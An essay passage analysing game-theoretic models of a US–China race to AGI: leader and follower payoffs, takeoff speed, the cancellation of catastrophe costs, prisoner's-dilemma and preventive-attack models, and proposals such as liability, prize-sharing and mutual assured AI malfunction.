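A lead of a few months can also matter more than it seems to. In the May comparison, the average gap was 8 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues treat better automated researchers as a substitute for more of them, and their figures imply that a follower 8 points behind would need 3 to 11 times as much computing power to do the same amount of automated research. The estimates behind this range are old and come from two studies with different tasks, but the conclusion is unfavourable to China, which has fewer chips to begin with.

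### Does a lead in AI become power?

CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically give a state geopolitical dominance. The state would need to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to find them. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political effects at home and abroad. Loss of control would hurt the leader, and the political effects could too.

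Organizations have been slow to put AI to use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Graylin writes that the US military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for its most sensitive work, and cites reports that it used a 20-month-old model to plan recent operations against Iran. If approval takes the leader 12 months and copying takes the follower six, a follower that can approve its copy in less than six months will deploy the model first. AGI might shorten these delays by doing some of the work, so they are weak evidence of how long it would take to put AGI to use.

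Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance would be decisive. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but a state one level ahead probably would not. Military strength also depends on how many weapons a country can build, and robots have improved more slowly than software. The leader would have to overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent to be safe from retaliation. A rival that saw itself falling behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres that ran it.

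One reply is that a very fast takeoff would carry the leader through many levels before anyone could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that more efficient algorithms might produce such a lead, and that AI might also help laboratories prevent theft. But they argue that the faster AI improves, the more likely its makers are to lose control of it, in which case no state would have the advantage. That risk would lower the expected value of leading, but it would not make following attractive.

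Their illustrative payoffs confirm this. A state that races alone gets 4 if winning brings dominance, and they cut this to 3 to reflect their doubts that it does. Each state also gets 3 when both hold back, so racing alone no longer beats mutual restraint and the temptation to break a truce is weaker. But a state that holds back while its rival races still gets 0. The leader's payoff L therefore still exceeds the follower's payoff F, so their argument does not turn the contest into a war of attrition.

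CNAS is implicitly more optimistic about following. It advises the US government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first, which makes sense only if a late copy is still worth having.

### What takeoff speed does to L and F

Takeoff speed determines how far ahead the leader is when the follower finishes its copy. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the time between AGI and superintelligence. That time is 72 years with no feedback from AI to AI research, and it falls to 53 years, 12 years, 2.7 years and about five months as the feedback gets stronger. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate the mechanism, so these times are not forecasts.

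How much a six-month lag matters depends on how long the leader takes to get from AGI to superintelligence. If that takes 12 years and progress is even, the leader is only 4 per cent of the way there when the follower reaches AGI. If it takes 2.7 years, the leader is 19 per cent of the way there, and if it takes five months, the leader already has superintelligence.

Suppose that being ahead all the way from AGI to superintelligence is worth 200 to the leader, and a shorter lead is worth proportionally less. The follower still saves 40 by copying. The table gives L − F for three lengths of lag:

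| Takeoff | AGI to superintelligence | 4-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 12 years | −34 | −32 | −23 |
| Fast | 2.7 years | −15 | −3 | 34 |
| Very fast | 5 months | 108 | 160 | 160 |

The 200 is invented, but the pattern does not depend much on it. In a slow takeoff, a head start of a few months is worth little, and following has the higher payoff. In a very fast takeoff, leading has a far higher payoff, and the gap would be even wider if the leader used superintelligence to keep its rival from getting AGI at all. Between these extremes, the lag between the two sides determines which payoff is higher. At today's lag of four to seven months, the payoffs are nearly equal, so neither side could be confident about whether it was in a preemption game or a war of attrition.

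Where F exceeds L, the contest is a war of attrition only if both states lose something by waiting. If the price of a programme falls quickly whether or not anyone launches, L rises and both states can wait without loss. If the price falls mainly because somebody does the research, it will not fall much while both states hold back. The contest is then a war of attrition, in which each state goes without the benefits of AGI until one of them pays for a programme.

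A fast takeoff need not favour the leader, because heavy sharing of advances can speed up takeoff while making it harder for anyone to get far ahead. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three developers share so much that each one's improvements help the others. The first of them gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years when closed laboratories compete, even though the sharing developers put in 20 per cent less effort.

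This evidence suggests that following will most likely have the higher payoff at first, and that the contest will become a preemption game if the feedback strengthens, much as the two coffee shops went from waiting to racing. This could happen before the feedback is self-sustaining, because if both states foresee a race, they can start racing earlier.

The two states may also disagree about whether they are in a preemption game or a war of attrition. American laboratories expect self-improving software, which suggests a fast takeoff, while many Chinese scientists expect robots, which suggest a slow one. A would then think that leading has the higher payoff, while B would think that following does. B would not want to launch first, so A could wait for its preferred date, as it does when B expects the prize in year 15. But evidence of a fast takeoff could make B want to lead even if it still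 expected AGI in year 10.

### Which facts would change the estimate

The most useful number would be the gain in research productivity from each ECI point. A figure well above 15 per cent would point towards a preemption game. In Burtsev's model, however, even a self-sustaining acceleration may take time to show and may end as progress gets harder. Laboratories could help by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, as Cunningham and colleagues ask.

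A longer lag would have the same effect. The lag could grow if American companies kept their best models private, stopped rivals from distilling them and made theft much harder. In the table, if takeoff is fast, leading and following are nearly tied with a six-month lag, but leading is clearly better with a 12-month lag. Better security at the laboratories could therefore start a race, as higher copying costs did in the earlier example.

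Chips could matter as much as secrets. A state that stole a finished AGI but could run only a tenth as many copies would get much less than the full 100 from it, which lowers F. If China closed its chip gap, F would rise and China would have less to fear from coming second. But its own programme would also be cheaper, which would raise L.

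## Does fear of a shared catastrophe delay the first move?

Fear of a shared catastrophe delays the first move only if each state thinks its rival might wait too. Tan models a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy AGI. That state faces the same danger whether it leads or follows, so even a large danger gives it no reason to hold back. A RAND model also covers states that expect each other to hold back, and a large enough danger deters those states.

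### How the cost of ruin drops out

In Tan's model, two states can each deploy a finished AGI worth V, at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value while the leader keeps the rest. Otherwise both states are ruined, at a cost of D to each. The payoffs are:

L = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

F = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π) × D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when we set L equal to F. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

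Suppose that I is 10, D is 100, π is 0.8 and the follower gets nothing. Leading beats following once V exceeds 10/0.8, or 12.5. The leader expects to gain from deploying only when V exceeds 37.5, because 0.8V has to cover the leader's expected loss from ruin, which is 20, as well as I. The two states together expect to gain only when V exceeds 62.5, because ruin would hit both. The table shows how these thresholds change with the cost of ruin and the probability of safety.

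| Cost of ruin, D | Probability of safety, π | Leading beats following | Leader expects a gain | Both together expect a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 150.0 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 10.4 | 14.6 | 18.8 |

Between the first two thresholds, each state would rather lead than follow even though it expects to lose by leading. Tan calls this range the suicide region. Doubling D leaves the preemption threshold at 12.5 and raises the other two, so the region widens from 25 to 50.

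Two formulas in Tan's May 2026 draft contain errors. Proposition 2's condition for a suicide region to exist includes V, which does not affect the comparison between the two thresholds. The correct condition is D > S × I / [(1 − π)(1 − 2S)], so if the follower gets nothing (S = 0), any positive loss from ruin (D) is enough. Proposition 3 measures the region's width by subtracting the higher threshold from the lower one. Tan states that this difference rises with D, but it is negative and falls. Subtracting the lower threshold from the higher one corrects the sign. Neither error affects Tan's conclusions.

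### What the comparison takes for granted

A state gets F if its rival deploys now. If neither deploys, there is no ruin and each gets 0. Setting L equal to F leaves out this possibility.

Suppose V is 30. A state loses 6 by deploying and 20 if its rival deploys first. It should therefore deploy only if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that its rival is about to. (This assumes that a state that decides to deploy gets in first, and that if neither deploys now, neither ever will.) When the follower gets nothing, the chance must exceed:

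1 − (πV − I) / [(1 − π) × D]

| Value of AGI, V | Leader's payoff if D = 100 | Chance needed if D = 100 | Chance needed if D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | −20 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | −14 | 70% | 85% |
| 30 | −6 | 30% | 65% |
| 37.5 | 0 | 0% | 50% |

A state would deploy at the preemption threshold of 12.5 only if it were certain that its rival was about to. Above that threshold, the worse the catastrophe, the stronger the evidence a state needs that its rival is about to deploy. The severity of the catastrophe therefore matters whenever a state is unsure what its rival will do.

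This weakens one of Tan's predictions. Tan argues that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race, because it would raise D without changing the prize for winning. But if an accident made both states raise their estimate of D from 100 to 200, a state facing a V of 30 would need to be 65 per cent sure that its rival would move, instead of 30 per cent.

Tan also contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, in which a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In that comparison, a nuclear state that holds back gets a payoff of roughly 0, because the threat of retaliation stops its rival from striking. Two states that both hold back from deploying AGI also get 0, but nothing in Tan's model stops one from deploying while the other holds back.

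Joint waiting can still break down. Suppose V is rising steadily and both states know that it will pass 37.5. Once it does, each would gain by deploying even if its rival never did, so each expects the other to move. Just before that point, a state would lose almost nothing by deploying but 20 by being left behind, so it deploys a little earlier. By the same backward reasoning as in the earlier races, the first move comes when V is 12.5, and both states expect to lose 20.

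This reasoning requires some value of V at which a state would deploy without pressure from its rival. A worse catastrophe raises that value, which can make a race avoidable if V never reaches it. Suppose both states know that AGI will never be worth more than 50. If D is 100, deploying alone becomes worthwhile at 37.5, which V can pass, so the waiting unravels. If D is 200, deploying alone is not worthwhile until V reaches 62.5, which it never will. Both states can then wait, as the firms did in late joint adoption, although a rush is still an equilibrium if each expects the other to rush.

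Progress in safety could restore the starting point. In Tan's model, π rises with the years spent on safety research. If V is 50 and D is 200, a state would gain by deploying alone once π passed 0.84. If both states foresaw this, they might rush to deploy long before AGI was that safe.

The thresholds also leave out what a state gains by waiting for safer AI. Tan compares leading and following at a single moment and leaves the value of the option to wait as a question for future research. If safety research raised π to 0.8 after eight years, π would reach 0.96 after sixteen. When D is 100, each state's expected loss from ruin would then fall from 20 to 4, which would give two states that could trust each other to wait a strong reason to do so.

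### When a state trusts its own safety work more

So far, both states think that AGI would be equally safe whoever deployed it. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, the cost of ruin no longer cancels out. When the follower gets nothing, leading beats following by:

L − F = π(own) × V − I + D × [π(own) − π(rival)]

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. Suppose D is 100 and a state thinks its own AGI has a 0.8 chance of being safe, while its rival's has a 0.75 chance. The state's preemption threshold then falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If D is 200, the threshold falls to zero, so the state would rather deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing. Fear of catastrophe then speeds up the race, and the state that worries most about its rival's carelessness has the most reason to hurry. Tan says that AI company heads Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have justified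 racing this way.

Fear has the opposite effect on a state that thinks its rival is more careful. If the state thinks its own AGI has a 0.75 chance of being safe and its rival's has a 0.8 chance, its threshold is 20 when D is 100 and about 27 when D is 200.

### Liability and prize-sharing

The first of Tan's two proposed remedies is liability. A state would have to pay a deposit into escrow, or buy a catastrophe bond, before it deployed AGI. Only the leader could lose the deposit, so it would not cancel out. In Tan's formula, a deposit of D raises the preemption threshold from 12.5 to 37.5, and a deposit of 2D raises it to 62.5, where the two states together break even.

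The formula does not quite match the proposal. Tan writes that a state would lose its deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. In the formula, the state loses the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20 per cent probability here. If the loss were certain, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect as the formula's 200.

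Liability delays deployment but doesn't make the race any better for the states. A deposit of 200 delays the first deployment until V is 62.5, but only by making leading as bad as following, and both the leader and the follower then expect to lose 20. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller deposits would still help. A harder problem for Washington and Beijing is that no authority has power over both of them and could hold the money.

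The second remedy is to promise the follower a share of the prize, through an agreement often called a windfall clause. The share that raises the preemption threshold to the point where both states together break even is:

S* = (1 − π) × D / [I + 2(1 − π) × D]

With the original numbers, this is 20/50, or 0.4.

| Follower's share | Leading beats following | Leader expects a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
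| 0.2 | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| 0.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

At a share of 0.4, the suicide region disappears. The first deployment comes when both states expect to break even, instead of losing 20 each as they do under liability. A share of 0.2 delays the first deployment, but the suicide region remains about as wide as before.

Tan argues that setting the follower's share too high is safer than setting it too low, since delay does less harm than ruin. But if the follower got half, leading would always be worth 10 less than following, because only the leader pays to deploy. If waiting also reduced the states' payoffs, they would be in a war of attrition. Easy copying could raise the follower's share without a treaty. A promise to share also depends on the leader's willingness to honour it once it has AGI.

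In Tan's account, monitoring calms a race while it shows that the rival is years from being able to deploy. Once it shows that the rival is about to succeed, the state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

### When restraint lowers the risk

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models two states that each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate and take less care over safety. Exactly one state will reach AGI first, and each has an even chance if both choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both bear a shared cost, c, when AGI arrives.

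Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser 20, a gap of 80, and x is 0.3. The table shows a state's expected payoff.

| Shared cost, c | State's own choice | Rival keeps a normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Normal pace | 60 | 34 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| 20 | Normal pace | 60 | 24 |
| 20 | Accelerate | 56 | 40 |

If the rival accelerates, the state gains 16 by accelerating too instead of keeping a normal pace. This gain doesn't depend on c, because the state bears the shared loss either way. This is Tan's cancellation effect. If the rival keeps a normal pace, accelerating creates the danger, so the state gains 16 − c.

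The states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x) × (gap between the prizes) is larger than the shared cost c. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which each accelerates only if it expects the other to, so they may both hold back or both accelerate.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest between Washington and Beijing a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would bring decisive military power, a race to build it would raise the risks of war and loss of control so much that both sides would do better to cooperate. Tan, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that both understand the technology is unsafe but fear the other getting it first even more. He replies that the trust dilemma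 describes states before a race begins, while in his own model the race is under way and each state assumes its rival is accelerating. The disagreement is therefore largely about what Washington and Beijing already believe about each other.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how large a catastrophe has to be to deter a state from racing to superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins causes none. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. The table shows results from their formulas for two equally capable states, with the harm from a catastrophe given as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

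| Contest | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about who will win | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two figures, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Uncertainty makes pausing more attractive because it makes racing less likely to decide who wins.

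When one state is clearly ahead, one may pause while the other races. If the stronger state would win 88 per cent of the time when both made the same choice, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, the stronger state would pause and the weaker one would race. This is because the stronger state gains little from extra speed, which is the weaker state's main hope of winning.

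A "pause" in this model is milder than the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues want to defend, because even if both states pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence, but does so safely. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government considers the loss 1.6 times as large as the prize. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

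### States that expect AGI at different times

Abraham and colleagues also consider a contest played in rounds. In each round, AGI arrives with probability q. Until it does, both states collect an interim return that depends on how fast each is going. A state that holds back might earn more, for example, by using the money and chips it saves to spread today's AI through its economy.

Suppose a normal pace earns a state 1 more per round than accelerating, whatever its rival does. The average number of rounds before AGI arrives is (1 − q)/q, so this is also the total interim gain from restraint. A state that expects its rival to show restraint will do the same if:

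(0.5 − x) × (gap between the prizes) − c < (1 − q)/q

With a gap of 80, x at 0.3 and c at 10, the left side is 6. If the rival accelerates, c cancels out and the left side is 16.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both states agree on q and leave differing perceptions for later work. Allowing the states to disagree is simple, because each can apply the test using its own estimate of q.

| Expected chance of AGI per round | Interim gain from restraint | If the rival keeps a normal pace | If the rival accelerates |
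|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | Accelerate | Accelerate |
| 10% | 9 | Normal pace | Accelerate |
| 5% | 19 | Normal pace | Normal pace |

States A and B face the same prizes and the same catastrophe, and disagree only about when the payoff will arrive. If A expects a 30 per cent chance of it arriving in each round and B expects 5 per cent, A accelerates and B does not, whatever the other does.

B's doubts can make fear of catastrophe more effective at restraining A. B holds back whatever A does. If c rises from 10 to 14, accelerating gains A only 2, less than the 2.3 it expects from restraint, so A holds back too, and mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. If both states expected 30 per cent, the same rise in c would make mutual restraint possible, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to.

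At the lower shared cost of 10, however, B's doubts remove a threat that could have restrained A. Abraham and colleagues examine a "grim trigger" agreement, under which both states keep a normal pace until one breaks the agreement, and then both accelerate for good. Suppose both expect a 30 per cent chance of AGI arriving in each round, and that a state earns an interim return of 1 at a normal pace and nothing when it accelerates. Keeping the agreement is worth 62.3 to each. A state that breaks it has an expected payoff of 66 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it doesn't, because both then accelerate. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth 54.8 on average, so both keep it.

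If B expects a 5 per cent chance, A need not fear this punishment. Once A has accelerated, B expects 53 from keeping a normal pace and 50 from accelerating too. B would lose 3 by carrying out the threat, and A can foresee that B won't do it. A therefore gets 66 by accelerating and 62.3 by holding back. Two states that both expected AGI soon could have restrained each other, but here A accelerates because B doubts that AGI will arrive soon.

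These results depend on restraint earning more than acceleration until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 20 and accelerating earns 1 more per round, perhaps because fast development attracts customers. B expects to collect that extra income for 19 rounds, so it accelerates whatever A does. A would have held back if B had, but because B accelerates, A does too. A state that doubts AGI will come soon can therefore start a race for ordinary commercial reasons.

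The model also leaves out an important possibility, that acceleration makes AGI arrive sooner. In the model, acceleration changes which state reaches AGI first but doesn't change q. If racing also raised q, a state that accelerated would shorten the period in which both could collect interim returns.

### More competitors and mutual sabotage

Tan argues that the cancellation effect would survive with more than two players, because ruin would harm every player. But the number of players may determine whether the outcome they race toward is worth reaching. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI when the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

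Dziuda explains that a catastrophe caused by one firm would hit the others anyway, so each may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). The same account describes a way out that is missing from Tan's model. A firm that credibly commits to slowing down gives its competitors a reason to do the same, and all of them can end up better off. Governments have different aims from firms, and the United States and China each contain several competing laboratories, so it is unclear which side of the critical number their contest falls on.

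*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) adds sabotage to the choices of the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Root finds that competition becomes less stable when rounds repeat, when AGI makes "wonder weapons" possible, and when a state can attack first. In the grim trigger agreement, by contrast, repetition helps states cooperate. Conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

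## Which is more dangerous, two states rushing or one rushing alone?

Two states rushing towards AGI are more likely to cause an accident than one state rushing alone, provided the lone state knows that no other state is rushing. A lone rush is more likely to end with one state dominating the other. War is most likely if a waiting state changes its mind late, when it can no longer catch up and may attack instead.

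The comparison covers four situations:

- A and B both rush.
- A rushes and knows that B is waiting.
- A rushes because it wrongly believes that B is racing too.
- A rushes while B waits, until B suddenly decides that AGI is near.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a race between the United States and China could end with a rival overtaking the United States, a war, or people losing control of AI. Being overtaken matters most if the winner can dominate the loser for good. The harms to compare are therefore war, lasting domination by one state, and accidents caused by haste.

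### Accidents caused by haste

Suppose an unhurried programme has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a hurried one has a 15 per cent chance. Roussel and colleagues use the 15 per cent figure for a state that races. If A knows that B is waiting, A can take its time, and the risk is 5 per cent. If A wrongly believes that B is racing, A rushes unnecessarily, and the risk is 15 per cent. If both rush, the risk is at least 15 per cent, and about 28 per cent if the two programmes' risks are independent.

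These figures assume that a state with time to spare uses it to make AI safer. It might just save money, as A does in the prize example when it waits for launch costs to fall. Competition among its own companies could also keep up the pressure to rush. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that competing companies already cut corners on safety. American laboratories would probably keep doing so even if China had no AGI programme. But if the United States were rushing alone, Washington could lower the risk by regulating its own laboratories, without the treaty that a two-sided race would require.

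### Domination by one state

When both states rush, the loser is likely to finish close behind. In Burtsev's 2.7-year takeoff, a rival six months behind reaches AGI long before the leader has superintelligence. A rival that starts only after seeing the leader reach AGI, and then takes three years, gets to AGI after the leader already has superintelligence.

A waiting state can limit this danger by keeping the ability to catch up. Chinese laboratories release open models only months behind the best American ones, so China could hold back from a crash programme and still catch up fairly quickly. The danger is greater if the leader stops releasing its best models or if the waiting state lacks the chips to run a copy.

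Even a long lead might not bring domination. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could not test such a strike beforehand, and the defender could use decoys and other countermeasures. If Fearon is right, the leader could grow far richer than its rival and still be unable to invade it safely.

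If the leader is wrong, his own citizens may suffer too. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI strong enough to dominate other states would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. They think such power would probably be incompatible with democratic checks and balances, especially if the government had built the AI quickly and in secret.

### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

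Suppose B would lose 100 if A built AGI, because A could then impose its terms. B can prevent this with a strike, but would lose 60 by striking, including the expected retaliation. If B discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, a loss of 100 in 15 years is equivalent to a loss of 47 today, so striking would leave B worse off. The same loss in one year is equivalent to 95 today, so striking would leave B better off by 35. B gains from a strike only if it expects the loss within about ten years, so A is protected from attack if B doubts that AGI will arrive that soon.

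Both states would prefer a deal to a strike, but B cannot trust A to keep one. Suppose A promised to take only 30 from B once it had AGI. Because that loss is a year away, B would count it as 29 today, and if it believed the promise it would have no reason to strike. But once A had AGI, it would gain by taking the other 70 as well, and B could no longer stop it. B can foresee this, so it strikes now.

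Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon set out the logic in 1995, and Robert Powell developed it in 2006. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell's work as the standard example of how a shift in power can cause war even between states with complete information. Better intelligence would not solve the problem between A and B, because B already knows exactly what A can do and what it will want.

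B will strike now only if it also expects striking later to be worse. If B can strike in six months at the same cost of 60, waiting is slightly better, because B postpones the cost and may learn that A's programme has failed. B strikes today only if it expects that, within six months, the cost will rise above about 61.5 or the strike will become less likely to work. For example, B may have a reason to strike sooner if A is moving its data centres underground.

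The example assumes that one strike removes the threat for good. If the strike only delayed A's AGI by two years, it would be worth 9 to B, far less than B would lose by striking. It would be worthwhile only if the delay were about 20 years, or if B could use a shorter delay to catch up. Even when the loss is a year away, B also gains nothing by striking if the chance of success is below 63 per cent.

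### What makes an attack more likely

The most detailed study of the question is by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which they later revised as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Their framework has four variables:

1. How the balance of power is expected to shift.
2. How well an attack or another preventive measure would work.
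3. What it would cost.
4. Whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable in any case.

In the worked example, the size and date of B's loss represent the first variable, and the strike's chance of success and its cost of 60 represent the next two. The fourth affects how much of the 100 B expects to lose. If B thought there was only a 50% chance that A would use its advantage, B's expected loss would be 50, less than the cost of striking, so B would not strike however soon AGI was due.

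Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes the revised study on the beliefs that make an attack most likely. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that they could use force without starting a general war. The danger is greater still if they expect change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. In the example, if the strike led to a nuclear exchange in which B lost more than 100, no expected date of AGI would justify the strike.

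Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The example suggests a possible reason. If AGI made A so strong that it would lose only 30 from a strike instead of 60, A would gain by attacking a rival that was as much as 24 years from ending a monopoly worth 100. A lone rush leaves a longer monopoly to defend, so it could lead to war after it succeeds. However, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the only nuclear monopoly in history, from 1945 to 1949.

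History also suggests that fear of an imminent attack seldom starts wars. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three such preemptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. But his count leaves out preventive wars, such as the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and an attack on an AGI programme would usually be preventive.

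Nuclear rivals have avoided all-out war so far, but AI may make their relative strength harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, so two rivals might both expect to win a war. They also fear that a race would encourage states, especially a weaker state that was losing ground, to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons.

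### When the waiting state changes its mind

How B reacts to the news that AGI is near depends on how much time B has left. Suppose B can respond with a crash programme, which costs 45, or a strike, which costs 60 and is certain to work. The table shows B's expected gain from each compared with doing nothing, using invented chances of catching up.

| Years until B expects the loss | Value today of avoiding it | Chance that a crash programme catches up | Gain from a crash programme | Gain from a strike |
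|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 47 | 90% | −2 | −13 |
| 10 | 61 | 80% | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 78 | 50% | −6 | 18 |
| 1 | 95 | 5% | −40 | 35 |

If B expects the loss in 15 years, it does best to wait. If it changes its mind with ten years left, it joins the race. With five years left, an even chance of catching up is not enough to justify the cost of a crash programme, and with one year left B has almost no chance of catching up, so in both cases it does better to strike. A late change of mind is therefore more dangerous than an early one, because it leads B to start a war rather than race.

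RAND has tested how Americans might react to a rival's sudden change of mind. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president. The participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later in the scenario, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it called AGI and asked for government support.

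Participants in the exercise who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and one faster than normal government procedures allow. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American work or countering China's. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. However, the participants did not face the consequences of a real war. The exercise also put the Americans in the lead when their rival realised AGI's importance, so it is weaker evidence of what a state would do if it realised this when already far behind.

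### Comparing the four situations

| Situation | Accident | War | Lasting domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rush | High | Moderate, and higher if one falls behind | Less likely, because the loser is close behind |
| A rushes, knowing that B is waiting | Lowest, if A uses its spare time for safety | Low while B remains sceptical | More likely, unless B can copy quickly |
| A rushes, wrongly believing that B is racing | High | Low from B, but A may attack | More likely, unless B can copy quickly |
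| B changes its mind late | High, because both now hurry | Highest | Likely if B neither attacks nor catches up |

A false belief that a rival is racing combines much of the worst of the other situations. A takes the risks of a two-sided race and may also end up with the long lead of a lone rush. It might even attack a programme that does not exist. If A thinks that B is a year from AGI, a strike seems to save A 35, as it did for B, but it saves nothing. The planners of the Iraq invasion similarly feared weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

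A lone rush by a well-informed state looks safer than a race between two, but the sceptical rival may change its mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophic accident or war is 20 per cent if both rush, 5 per cent if A rushes while B stays sceptical, and 50 per cent if B changes its mind late. The lone rush is then safer only if the chance that B changes its mind late is below one in three. Anyone who thinks domination by A would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe would set that limit lower.

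Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to superintelligence because they think a state that does so runs a serious risk that a rival will go to war to stop it. They allow three exceptions: the rival does not realise what superintelligence means, the project stays secret, or the rival thinks it can win the race itself.

They dismiss the first exception because the argument for racing depends on states being well informed. But if A and B start with different priors, A can be convinced that superintelligence is near and decisive while B is not. The exception then applies, and A can rush with little risk of war while B remains unconvinced. The third exception implies that a close race may be safer from attack than a lopsided one, since a state that still hopes to win has less reason to attack.

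### Threatening to sabotage a rival's programme

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter one another from rushing. A state that tried to get superintelligence alone would expect sabotage by its rivals, ranging from covert interference to open attack. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

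Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay the American programme by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold.

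The same estimates imply a 17 per cent chance that China would act and the United States would refuse to back down. That is high for an outcome that could end in a world war. It also seems to conflict with Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely, though Delaney's estimates include sabotage well short of war and are one person's judgement.

The main weakness of the proposal when two states disagree about dates is that only a state that takes superintelligence seriously will threaten to stop a rival from building it. Delaney notes that many influential people in China seem to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so American progress might take China by surprise. A sceptical B would not deter A early in A's programme. If B changed its mind later, it might start threatening A when A was close to finishing and least willing to stop.

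In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the proposal's threat is not credible because neither state could destroy the other's AI industry without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that no clear threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, which they say could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeats their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

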